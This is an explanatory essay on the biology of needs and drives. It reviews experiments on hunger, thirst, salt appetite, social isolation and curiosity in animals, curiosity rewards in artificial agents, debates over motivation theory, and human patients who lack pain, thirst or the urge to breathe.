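Depriving an animal of food is a crude way to study hunger. *Optogenetic and chemogenetic insights into the food addiction hypothesis* explains that hunger depends on hormones that travel slowly from the body to the brain, which makes it hard to tell what each circuit does. Since about 2010, researchers have been able to switch particular kinds of neuron on and off in a healthy animal.

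The best-known hunger neurons lie at the base of the hypothalamus and make a substance called agouti-related protein, or AgRP. Fasting makes them more active. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein and shone light on them through an optical fibre. Well-fed mice started eating voraciously within minutes, without any training, and chose food over water. Activating about 800 neurons was enough, and the mice ate more when the light activated more neurons or flashed faster. Adult mice fail to eat when these neurons are silenced or killed.

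Thirst has dedicated neurons, many of them in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that detects how concentrated the blood is. In 2015 Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker used light to activate one group of these neurons in mice that had already drunk all they wanted. The mice drank at once and stopped when the light went off. Activating a second group of neurons made thirsty mice stop drinking. Changing the activity of the thirst circuit was therefore enough to start or stop drinking. The mice that had already drunk their fill had no shortage of water, so an expectation of finding water, or a memory of it, can't explain why they suddenly drank again.

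These experiments also bear on an old dispute about what a drive is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how psychologists once thought of motivation as an unpleasant state that animals act to reduce, and later mainly as attraction to rewards. Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice learned to avoid flavours and places that had accompanied activity in their hunger neurons, which fits the older view. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) supports the newer one. Stimulating the neurons only before food arrived made mice eat heavily for tens of minutes after the stimulation had stopped, apparently because it had made food more rewarding. Hunger may well be unpleasant and also make food more attractive. A model that defines reward as a fall in drive captures the relief from hunger better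 than the attraction of food, and the rats that gnawed a dry metal lever got no relief from doing so.

### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

For years, neuroscientists assumed that hunger neurons simply track the state of the body, becoming active as energy runs low and falling silent as a meal reaches the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, checked this by recording from AgRP neurons in freely moving mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and measured the light through an optical fibre. After a night without food, the mice responded like this:

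| What the mouse encountered | Change in hunger-neuron signal | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food pellet | −37% | 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | −54% | 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter in a container, visible but out of reach | −39% | 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter hidden under the cage, smell only | −12% | 1 minute |
| Rubber stopper the size of a pellet | +5% | 5 minutes |

With the ordinary pellet, 96% of the drop in the neurons' activity came before the first bite. The effect of the hidden peanut butter wore off within eight minutes. When the researchers took a pellet away after two minutes, the neurons became active again, but the recovery took more than ten times as long as the drop. In mice that weren't hungry, a pellet had almost no effect, but peanut butter still reduced the signal by 24%.

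The fibre measures the average activity of many neurons, which could hide some that behave differently. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded single neurons and also found steep drops in firing when food became available, so the averages probably reflect the general pattern.

Thirst neurons also respond before the blood changes. Christopher Zimmerman, Zachary Knight and colleagues found in 2016 that neurons in the subfornical organ quieten within about a minute of drinking, well before the water has diluted the blood. The same neurons become more active during a meal, before the food has made the blood more concentrated. Prediction also prepares the digestive system for a meal. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes Pavlov's discovery that signs of food make an animal's mouth, stomach and pancreas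 release their juices before it eats.

If hunger and thirst depended only on the state of the blood, they would respond too late, and a thirsty rat would drink far too much before it stopped. The neurons behind these needs seem to combine signals of the present shortage with a forecast of how soon it will end. But the forecast has little effect without a shortage. Well-fed mice, for example, respond only weakly to a food pellet.

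Activating hunger neurons makes mice eat, yet these neurons fall silent just when a mouse begins to eat. The meal probably continues because hunger that builds up beforehand makes food more rewarding for some time, even after the neurons go quiet. This lasting effect depends on neuropeptide Y, one of three chemical messengers the neurons release. Mice whose hunger neurons couldn't make neuropeptide Y no longer ate in response to earlier stimulation, while removing either of the other two messengers didn't have this effect.

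These results suggest that needs and predictions work together. Some of the brain's predictions about food affect the hunger neurons themselves, so we can't correctly explain when an animal is hungry without including prediction.

### Which parts are reflexes

In hunger and thirst, the movements of the mouth are the best candidates for what Bach calls a "reflex". Jacob Steiner described babies' facial reactions to tastes in the early 1970s, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted his method for rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists the main reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and wipe their chins when they taste bitter quinine. Horses, apes and human babies make some of the same movements.

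In 1978 Grill and Norgren cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem in a group of rats. The rats still swallowed sugar and gaped at quinine, and they stopped swallowing when they were full. But they didn't look for food, so the researchers had to feed them through a tube. They also never learned to reject a taste that had made them ill. The brainstem alone can therefore distinguish tastes and control the mouth, but it can't organise a search for food or learn which tastes to avoid.

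The reaction to salt depends on more than the brainstem. Grill and two colleagues found in 1986 that rats whose brainstem had been disconnected from the forebrain didn't take in more salt when they ran short of sodium. But Dayan and Berridge point out that when Grill and another colleague removed only the neocortex, rats could still use earlier learning to adjust to a new salt appetite. The circuits that make salt attractive must therefore include parts of the forebrain below the cortex. This is consistent with Byrnes's idea that the hypothalamus is responsible, but it would also fit other structures, such as the amygdala.

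Dopamine neurons respond to the switch, but dopamine doesn't seem to cause it either. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded from dopamine neurons in six rats. Tasting salt reduced the neurons' activity below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium, but produced a larger response than sugar did when they were short of it. In other rats, the researchers silenced the nucleus accumbens, a major target of dopamine neurons. Sodium-depleted rats then drank less salt solution but still licked it an average of 323 times in an hour, whereas they almost stopped drinking water. Blocking only dopamine's action in that region didn't affect salt appetite. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the switch must happen somewhere else. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) presents evidence from rats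 with very little dopamine, which likewise suggests that dopamine makes rewards attractive to pursue but doesn't produce the pleasure of tasting them.

Even the mouth movements aren't reflexes in the strictest sense, since the same taste can produce different responses. In *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration*, rats injected with lithium chloride first accepted sugar, then rejected it as the lithium made them ill. Damage to one area of cortex delayed this change. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* distinguishes these stereotyped mouth movements from the flexible behaviour that brings an animal to food, and notes that learning can change both.

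That flexible behaviour is a reflex only in Bach's loose sense of the word. In the salt experiment, though, the link between the shortage and the value of the taste worked the first time, as a reflex would.

### What the experiments show about inheritance

Switching neurons on shows what they do at the time of the experiment, but not how they came to do it. An adult mouse has been hungry and then eaten thousands of times, so activity in its hunger neurons could drive eating partly because of what it has learned. This is true even of the mice in the 2011 experiment, which had no practice with the light. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice may learn that hunger comes back if they find food and don't eat it.

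It is also hard to tell how much of the anticipatory drop is inborn. Chen and colleagues saw it the first time they tested each mouse, but the mice had eaten ordinary pellets all their lives and could have learned to recognize them. Chocolate was new to them, yet their hunger neurons responded to it on first sight, which suggests that some of the recognition is inborn or carries over from other foods. The response became more than twice as fast by the fourth test, so learning also contributed.

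Serge Luquet, Richard Palmiter and colleagues reported in 2005 that adult mice starved after their hunger neurons were killed, while mice that lost these neurons soon after birth grew up and ate almost normally. So these neurons can't be the only source of a mouse's hunger drive. Other inherited circuits may take over in a young brain, or the mouse may learn to eat enough by some other route. The experiment doesn't show which, but it is another reason not to count each kind of cell as a separate need.

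An animal's response to a shortage is better evidence of an inherited drive when the animal has never had that shortage before, as in the salt lever experiment. But salt may be a special case, because the tongue can detect sodium directly and so evolution could link its taste to the shortage. Rats have no such link for thiamine, a vitamin they need to survive. In the 1960s Paul Rozin and Willard Rodgers found that rats short of thiamine turned to unfamiliar foods, even when the researchers had added the vitamin to the old food and left it out of the new one. The rats had apparently come to dislike the food they had been eating while they got ill. Rats can handle shortages of many different nutrients by disliking illness and learning which food to blame, so we can't assume they inherit a separate drive for each nutrient they need.

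## Experiments on the need for company and the need for information

The brain can monitor the levels of water, salt and sugar in the blood, but there is no such level for company. If animals inherit a need for company, their brains must work out from the senses how much of it they have had. It is therefore simpler to suppose that infants learn to want company because it comes with the milk and warmth they get from their mothers.

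### Mothers of cloth and wire

In the 1950s, many psychologists accepted that explanation. Harry Harlow tested it by separating newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each infant two warmed dummies, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. For half of the infants, only the wire dummy held a bottle of milk. These infants went to it to drink but spent most of the day clinging to the cloth one. When Harlow frightened them with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth dummy, although infants attached to their source of food would have run to the wire one.

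So the monkeys hadn't learned this attachment from being hungry and getting milk. It is less clear whether they wanted company. The cloth dummy never moved, groomed them or responded to them, and infants that grew up with nothing else became adults that couldn't mate or raise young normally. Harlow's group found that regular play with other infants prevented much of this damage. Soft contact seems to be one part of a larger need, or a cue for it. A genome could probably specify an attraction to softness about as easily as a fear of dark shapes overhead. That attraction would keep a real infant close to its mother, where it could learn the rest.

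### Mice that make up for lost time

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied company in the way that others had studied food. They took adult sisters that shared a cage, kept mice alone for up to five days, and then recorded ten-minute reunions. (They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate.)

Mice of all six strains sought more contact after isolation. The longer they had been alone, the sooner they approached, the more often they made contact and the longer each contact lasted. In the most sensitive strain, FVB, the effect grew over the first twelve hours and stopped growing after five days. One hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

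The isolated mice didn't investigate objects any more than usual, and they did no worse on tests of anxiety. They preferred a group of three mice to a single mouse, but were less interested than usual in strangers. This suggests that they wanted their group back, not just stimulation. The strains differed greatly, and the differences didn't match the strains' known sensitivity to stress. Genes probably explain much of the variation, though mothers of different strains may also raise their young differently.

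Liu and colleagues then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone, fell silent as soon as another mouse joined it, and became active again when that mouse left. A separate group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. The more active a mouse's isolation neurons were, the more contact it sought afterwards, but the activity of its reunion neurons was unrelated to how much contact it sought. Both groups responded far less to other events, such as getting food or being hung by the tail.

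The researchers used light to switch the neurons on and off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that lived in a group seek contact. If the light came on before a meeting, the mice sought more contact during it, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Hunger neurons also affect eating after they are no longer active. The mice avoided the chamber where the light came on, so the state is probably unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in isolated mice reduced the contact they sought.

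Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for contact but had no such effect on mice from a group. Silencing them during a reunion, however, didn't make mice seek more contact. Either the method silenced too few of the neurons, or the brain has other ways to register that the mouse has had enough company.

The unpleasantness of isolation is separable from the search for contact. When the researchers stimulated only the fibres that run from the isolation neurons to the lateral habenula, a region involved in aversion, the mice avoided the place but didn't seek more contact. Stimulating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus, where the hunger neurons are, made the mice eat less but didn't make them avoid the place or seek more contact. Other cells also contribute to the need for company. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* describes dopamine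 neurons in the brainstem whose inputs change after a short isolation, and whose activation makes mice more sociable.

Isolation's effect on hunger is less certain. The mice in Liu's study lost weight while alone, but *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice ate more during a short isolation, and that those that ate the most showed the strongest preference for company afterward.

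### How a mouse can tell that it is alone

Liu and colleagues put a perforated wall between sibling mice, so that they could hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, the mice sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Blind mice and mice that couldn't detect pheromones behaved normally. But mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company. Mice that lacked certain touch-sensitive nerve cells from birth sought less contact after isolation, perhaps because they notice less difference between being together and being alone.

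In a test based on Harlow's, FVB mice could choose between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. After a day alone they preferred the cloth, but mice that lived in a group had no preference. Thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, but not the bare one, reduced the contact that isolated mice sought afterwards. The cloth also reduced the activity of more than 90% of the isolation neurons that the researchers recorded. A piece of fabric can therefore partly satisfy a mouse's need for company, as lithium can satisfy a rat's appetite for the taste of sodium. We would expect this if the genome can specify only simple cues. The effect may not occur in all mice, since another strain, C57, didn't prefer the cloth even after a longer isolation.

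Warmth could also be part of the explanation, since mice huddle to keep warm and the laboratory, at 22 °C, was cool for them. Liu and colleagues argue against this because isolated mice entered the cloth tunnel more often but didn't stay in it longer. That makes warmth an unlikely reason for the preference, but it doesn't rule out that the mice also missed their siblings' heat.

These mice had plenty of food and water and no predators, so their cages were a rough version of Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. They still wanted company, which is hard to explain if all behaviour comes from a few expectations about the inside of the body. But they had all grown up with siblings, so the experiment can't show that they would have wanted company without that experience.

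The mice's drive for company grew over five days alone, which is some evidence that they were not merely expecting company. An expectation that experience can revise should be strongest on the first day and then fade. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* puts the harmful effects of chronic isolation at two weeks and beyond, and suggests that animals then shift from friendly to antisocial behaviour. By then the mice may have learned not to expect company. Or they may still need it, but isolation has damaged their ability to satisfy that need, as a starving animal may become too weak to eat. Recording from the isolation neurons for several weeks might show which is right, because the neurons should gradually become less active if the mice have learned not to expect company.

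### Ten hours alone or ten hours without food

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared ten hours without company with ten hours without food in 40 people, who then looked at food and social cues in a brain scanner. After isolation, they felt lonely and craved contact. Parts of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons responded to food cues after fasting and to social cues after isolation, and the response was larger in people who reported more craving.

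Activity in other brain regions differed between the two cravings. According to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, social cues activated the caudate and food cues activated the nucleus accumbens, both parts of the striatum. Isolation had a weaker effect on people who were already chronically lonely. This resembles what happens to mice after weeks alone, and the same two explanations are possible.

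Ten hours alone has a much smaller effect on most people than ten hours without food. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports how people rated their feelings on an ordinary day, a day alone and a day without food:

| Feeling | Change from the ordinary day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, when alone | +13.0 |
| Desire for contact, when alone | +14.2 |
| Hunger, without food | +33.4 |
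| Desire for food, without food | +34.8 |

After adjusting for how much the ratings varied, the effects of fasting were still almost twice as large as those of isolation. Isolation increased only the craving for contact, and fasting increased only the craving for food. Both cravings grew over the hours, as expected of a drive, though the craving for contact grew more slowly. Isolation may also have broader effects. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025) found that short-term isolation was associated with more reward seeking and reward learning in adolescents (*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*).

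These studies can't show that people inherit a need for company, because the participants had had years to learn that other people bring help, food and entertainment. The midbrain response is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same regions respond to cues for almost anything a person values, including money. The studies mainly show that, in people too, the drive for company grows with the shortfall and is distinct from hunger. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020) notes that researchers still don't know how much contact, or what kind, is enough to end the craving. For mice, much of the answer is touch. The answer must be more complicated for people, who often feel better after a telephone call.

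### Animals that want to know in advance

Information usually helps an animal get something else, such as food or safety. To test whether animals also want it for its own sake, experimenters have to offer them information they can't use. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) reports such a test with thirsty macaques. Each monkey was about to get either a large or a small drink of water, and could choose to see a symbol that revealed the size a few seconds early. The monkeys preferred to know early, even though their choice had no effect on the drink. The dopamine neurons that responded when a monkey expected more water also responded when it expected information.

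*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version with three options. One always led to an informative symbol, one did so half the time, and one always led to an ambiguous symbol. Suppose that the large and small drinks are equally likely and that the ambiguous symbol always looks the same. The options then compare as follows:

| Chance of an informative symbol | Learned early about the drink | Average surprise over the whole trial |
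|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0.5 bits | 2 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The 50% option has the most surprise because the monkey can't predict which type of symbol it will see. A monkey that only wanted to minimise surprise would avoid this option and have no preference between the other two. The monkeys preferred 100% to 50% and 50% to 0%, which is the order of the middle column. A theory in which information gain also has value, as it does in expected free energy, explains this order better. But the monkey finds out the size of the drink in every case, so the theory still has to explain why the monkey wants to know a few seconds sooner.

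Some animals give up food for such signals. In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. One gave food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed at once whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its lights did not indicate whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them less than half as much food.

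The pigeons, though, may just have liked the light that promised food, rather than being curious. Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues similarly proposed that animals seek advance information because they enjoy looking forward to a reward. That enjoyment alone doesn't explain the preference. If a monkey has an even chance of a large or a small drink, and looking forward to a certain large drink is worth 1 unit of pleasure and a certain small one 0, a monkey that gets the news early averages 0.5. A monkey that doesn't know also gets 0.5 if its pleasure is proportional to its chance of the large drink. Iigaya and colleagues therefore suggest that a prediction error increases the pleasure of anticipation. If good news doubles that pleasure, the monkey that knows averages 1 and has a reason to choose the information.

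*The value of what's to come* supports this account with brain scans of people. Activity in one region followed the value of anticipation while they waited, and dopamine regions responded when the news arrived. Other evidence fits the idea that information is itself a reward. *To know or not to know?* reports that people and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain and value it more when it comes earlier. The preference for early news fits both explanations, since early news also leaves more time for looking forward. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, an experiment with human brain waves, couldn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

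Under either explanation, prediction alone isn't enough to make the monkey choose. It must also value either knowing or the pleasure of waiting for a large drink, and only valuing knowing would be a need for information. Alternatively, monkeys may have learned to value information because it has so often been useful to them. In that case, their preference for it should fade over many sessions in which the information is useless.

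### Looking for something new

An animal can also look for new things without being rewarded for it. Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues reported in 2022 that monkeys would look at a familiar picture for a chance to see an unfamiliar one. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, many neurons in the zona incerta, a thin layer of cells below the thalamus, became more active if a new picture was likely to follow. Inactivating this region reduced the monkeys' search for novelty. Many of the dopamine neurons the team recorded didn't seem to control this search, so seeking novelty is at least partly separate from seeking ordinary rewards.

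The zona incerta appears to play a similar part in mice. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes a pathway that runs from the front of the cortex to the zona incerta and on to the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain. Activating the pathway increased the mice's intensive investigation and silencing it reduced this, but neither changed their superficial investigation. In people, novelty can make actions faster even without a reward, as *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* found with unfamiliar images.

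The neurons in the monkeys' zona incerta responded to the prediction that something new was about to appear. But the monkey also had to want the new thing, because a surprising event can make an animal freeze instead of explore. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* sets out a theory of human curiosity in which the brain appraises a prediction error, partly in the prefrontal cortex, before the person explores or holds back, so the same error can lead to either behaviour.

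It is less clear whether curiosity works like hunger. Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, kept monkeys in a closed box with a window they could open. He reported in 1957 that they opened it more often after a few hours with nothing to look at, as you would expect if curiosity were a drive like hunger. But while eating reduces hunger, learning about a subject often makes people more curious about it, because they discover new questions. Curiosity may therefore be better described as a primary reward without a set point, a fixed level at which an animal has had enough.

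### Machines that seek their own mistakes

With artificial agents, researchers can separate prediction from curiosity completely. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sequence model that has learned to predict what happens next in many environments. The researchers freeze the model's internal settings, but it can still use what it has just observed to improve its next prediction. They train a separate system, the policy, to choose actions, using a reward calculated from the model's predictions.

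Suppose that such an agent can visit a dark cupboard, a television that shows a new coin toss on every visit, or a box that always contains the same object, which could equally well be a ball or a cube. The cupboard never surprises the predictor. The television surprises it by 1 bit every time, and the box by 1 bit on the first visit only. Here is what 100 visits to each place would earn in total under three different rewards:

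| The agent earns reward for | Cupboard | Television | Box | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0 | 100 | 1 | Television |
| Avoiding surprise | 0 | −100 | −1 | Cupboard |
| Learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | Box |

The predictor is the same in all three rows, so the reward alone determines whether the agent keeps seeking out noise, stays in the dark or looks in the box. Without a reward, nothing in the predictor makes the agent go anywhere. Prediction error is an input to curiosity, much as blood sodium is an input to thirst, but something else has to make the agent act on either signal.

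The first row is known as the noisy-TV problem. Elmoznino and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the average reward for surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = information gained about how the environment works + unavoidable randomness

The first part shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but the second doesn't. Rewarding *learning progress* instead avoids the trap. The reward is then how much the model's prediction of an event improves after it learns from that event. For the television, the probability of heads is one half both before and after the toss, so the agent gets no reward. For the box, the probability rises from one half to one, so the agent does get a reward.

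Learning progress is hard to calculate in practice, because the model has to make the prediction again after it has learned. The researchers tried a substitute that compares the model's later predictions with and without a given observation. But this can reward an agent that has learned nothing about how the world works. For instance, seeing a ball's position helps an agent predict where the ball will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows all the laws of motion. The researchers proved that no reward based on a limited number of the model's predictions can measure the information gain correctly in every environment. Their substitute works much better in simpler cases, such as a series of experiments in which each result doesn't depend on the state left by the previous experiment.

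In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for surprise in 54 environments, many of them video games, and the agents often made good progress. Losing a life usually sends a player back to the start, which the agent can already predict, so it got more reward by staying alive and going further. But when the researchers put a television with random pictures in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent took much longer to learn to get through the maze.

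### Which kind of curiosity works best

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 rewards of this general type. An agent gets some of these rewards for prediction error, uncertainty or learning, which the researchers call curiosity. It gets others for visiting rarely seen states or for being able to produce distinct effects. Each agent explored without a task while it learned a model of its world. The researchers then tested how useful this model was for tasks such as walking, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

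Curiosity did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. In many of the movement tasks, some agents did as well after exploring on their own as agents that had trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51% of the performance of agents trained that way. Simple prediction error did surprisingly well there, which probably means the game has few sources of endless noise for an agent to get stuck on.

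The researchers also let the agents practise the tasks. In Craftax, the most successful reward combined novelty relative to recent events with novelty relative to everything the agent had ever seen. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. An earlier model from the same group, which also used two timescales of novelty, reproduced the exploration and brain activity of zebrafish.

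In these experiments, the rewards affected the model only through the experiences the agents collected. A predictor can learn only from the data it gets, and a curious animal gets better data. This helps explain why evolution might have added curiosity to an animal that could already predict.

An agent that wants to predict well in the long run has to explore, but this doesn't show that curiosity comes from prediction alone. Whether the agent has to explore depends on what it is tested on. If it only has to predict whatever it encounters, it can do well by staying in a cupboard, where little happens. If the test also covers places it wouldn't otherwise visit, it has to go out and learn about them, but someone, or natural selection, has to choose that test. An agent that selects its actions to improve its future predictions is also no longer a pure predictor, because it is rewarded for what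 its outputs bring about.

### Does naming a need explain anything?

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that psychologists rely too much on needs to explain behaviour. For example, self-determination theory uses a need for competence to explain why people explore, practise skills and look for praise. Murayama and Jach object that this names the cause without saying how it works. They don't consider the explanation circular, because researchers can use it to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. But they think researchers tend to stop at the name because "need for competence" sounds as solid as hunger, although hunger comes from a bodily shortage.

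They sketch a mechanism that could produce the same behaviour. A person notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer if the estimate is high enough. Finding the answer feels good, so she values similar information more next time. It also reveals new gaps, so the process starts again. An observer would say that she has a need for competence, but no part of the mechanism represents one.

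If this is right, Bach's model may include too many cognitive needs. It has separate needs for competence and certainty, but a single reward for information might produce much of both. At least one need would still remain. Murayama and Jach acknowledge that their mechanism assumes a motivation to seek rewarding information, and that such assumptions will remain until someone explains the underlying biology.

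In a reply published with the article, Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan's main objection was that a person who didn't want to know anything wouldn't notice or care about a gap in her knowledge. They think mechanisms explain how people pursue what they want, while needs explain why. They also cited school experiments in which students became more motivated after their teachers were trained to give them more autonomy. Murayama and Jach answered that such experiments show that the training works, but not that it works by satisfying a need for autonomy, because changing how teachers behave also changes many other things.

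Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) found that the main texts of self-determination theory use "competence" for having an effect on things, for doing a task well and for getting better at something. One can happen without the others. A baby with a rattle has an effect without intending any particular result, and a cook who has chopped onions for thirty years does it well without improving. Most of the standard questionnaires cover doing well and hardly cover improvement. Deterding and colleagues think that computer models could help define the need more precisely, and they see such models as an addition to the theory, not a replacement.

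The criticism is less convincing for the need for company. Murayama and Jach see no good evidence of a general signal in the brain that directs many kinds of behaviour towards a broad goal such as affiliation. The isolation neurons in mice come close to such a signal. They become more active as isolation continues, make a mouse seek contact, and affect its appetite. They are evidence only for a fairly narrow need in mice, and human friendship surely involves much more. But researchers can increase or reduce contact-seeking by changing the activity of particular cells, so the need for contact is no longer just a name for the behaviour.

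Friston and three colleagues, replying on behalf of predictive processing, agreed that needs are often black boxes. They proposed replacing the reward for information with expected free energy, which makes both information and preferred outcomes valuable. In their example, a student divides an evening between reading for an exam and cooking for friends. Her choice depends on what she expects of herself, such as whether she sees herself as an exceptional student. Murayama and Jach found this compatible with their own model but doubted that a brain could calculate the expected information gain at every moment from a lifetime of experience.

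The reply explains how a person might weigh learning against other things more clearly than a bare "need for competence" does. It doesn't explain why she wants to please her friends, because that preference is one of the theory's starting assumptions.

The philosopher David Spurrett suggested a more practical test in the same exchange. An animal has only one body, so a real motive must compete with the others for control of it. Contact seems to pass this test in mice, because the isolation neurons can suppress eating. Pigeons gave up more than half of their food for a coloured light, so the light passes too, whether the pigeons wanted the information or only the good news. To apply the test to competence, researchers would have to measure how much food, rest or company people will give up to master a skill that brings them nothing else.

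## Human cases in which a need is missing or altered

Some people lack a single feeling, such as thirst or pain. They still have the need but lack the drive that it normally produces. Their parents and doctors can tell them what their bodies require, so an adult who never feels thirsty can still know that people die without water. If this knowledge reliably made her drink, prediction might be able to replace thirst. Researchers can't test this on rats, which can't be told about dehydration.

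Damage to the hypothalamus can abolish thirst. The sodium in the patient's blood may then rise dangerously even when water is within reach. Doctors prescribe a fixed amount to drink each day and check it by weighing the patient. A schedule can therefore partly replace thirst, although it has to change in hot weather. Some of these patients also have memory damage, so it is hard to tell whether they forget to drink because they lack thirst or because their memory is poor.

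### Missing pain and missing breathlessness

Some children never feel pain, often because of mutations in a gene that pain-sensing nerves rely on. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething at six months and showed no distress at the wounds. Later she bit her tongue until it ulcerated. By age five, she had stopped biting her fingers after adults taught her and reasoned with her, and the sight of blood upset her.

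Teaching worked for a visible injury caused by one habit, but it helped less with hidden injuries. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot. Her foot was red but didn't hurt, so doctors mistook the break for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot.

Adults born unable to feel pain have had decades to learn what injures them, and they still get hurt. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who often burned his fingers with lit cigarettes after he took up smoking. In his thirties, painless fractures and many small injuries left his joints swollen, unstable and deformed. He surely knew that cigarettes burn, but knowing this did not prevent the burns. Protecting joints is harder still, because people with normal sensation shift their weight off a sore ankle many times a day without thinking about it, and hardly anyone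 could keep doing that deliberately.

The condition is so rare that most of the evidence comes from single families. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* covers five people, four of whom had the same mutation. Three of the five had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood. Parents who know about the condition watch their children closely, so the published injuries probably understate what would happen to a child who relied only on her own knowledge.

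Breathing is a harder case to interpret. When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, healthy people feel an urge to breathe that soon becomes overwhelming. According to *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing*, people with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome do not feel this urge or breathe harder in response. Mutations in one gene, PHOX2B, disrupt the part of the brainstem that senses carbon dioxide. Most patients breathe more or less normally while awake but need a ventilator when they sleep. *Congenital Central Hypoventilation Syndrome* puts the incidence at one in 148,000 to one in 200,000 births.

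In these patients, being awake seems to provide its own drive to breathe, which may come from the cortex or from deeper structures such as the hypothalamus. The drive doesn't seem to depend on knowing that they have to breathe, because affected babies know nothing about oxygen, yet they typically turn blue when they fall asleep, not when they are awake. This waking drive may interfere with thinking. *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans* describes one patient whose brainstem and frontal cortex were more closely coupled during unassisted breathing, and whose planning and attention improved on a ventilator.

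The American Thoracic Society advised in 2010 that children with the syndrome shouldn't take part in underwater swimming contests, because they can't feel themselves suffocating and are likely to stay down longer than other children. A child can learn to avoid these contests, but knowing the danger is a poor substitute for feeling when she needs to come up for air. The missing urge to breathe doesn't cause all of these patients' problems, however. *Impaired neural structure and function contributing to autonomic symptoms* reports that they also have trouble regulating blood pressure, temperature and glucose, and that their brain injury gets worse over time.

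Friston's defenders could accept all of this, because these patients have lost the bodily signal that would conflict with a fixed, inherited expectation. The cases are evidence against the idea that general knowledge can keep a body safe, but not against the idea that such an expectation can.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to make a substitute for pain. Many of his patients had lost feeling in their hands and feet through leprosy and kept injuring them. His team made gloves and socks with sensors that set off a sound or a light when pressure became harmful. The patients understood the warnings but often ignored them. Brand then replaced the sounds and lights with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. This worked better, until patients began switching the device off when they wanted to finish a job. To protect them, a warning had to be painful as well as accurate,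 and they had to be unable to turn it off.

### Hunger without a shortage

In people with inherited leptin deficiency, the drive to eat is much too strong. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and the brain treats a very low level as a sign of starvation. People who can't make leptin have a normal weight at birth but become severely obese in early childhood. *Genetic strategies to understand physiological pathways regulating body weight* describes how they look for food soon after finishing a meal. Leptin injections bring their hunger down to normal. *When Leptin Is Not There* reports that three adults from one Turkish family lost 47.5, 60.0 and 76.2 kg in 18 months of treatment.

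These adults stayed hungry even though they could see that they had plenty of fat and knew when they had just eaten. The injections changed how much food they wanted without giving them any new information about food. Their hunger depended on the hormone rather than on how much energy their bodies had stored.

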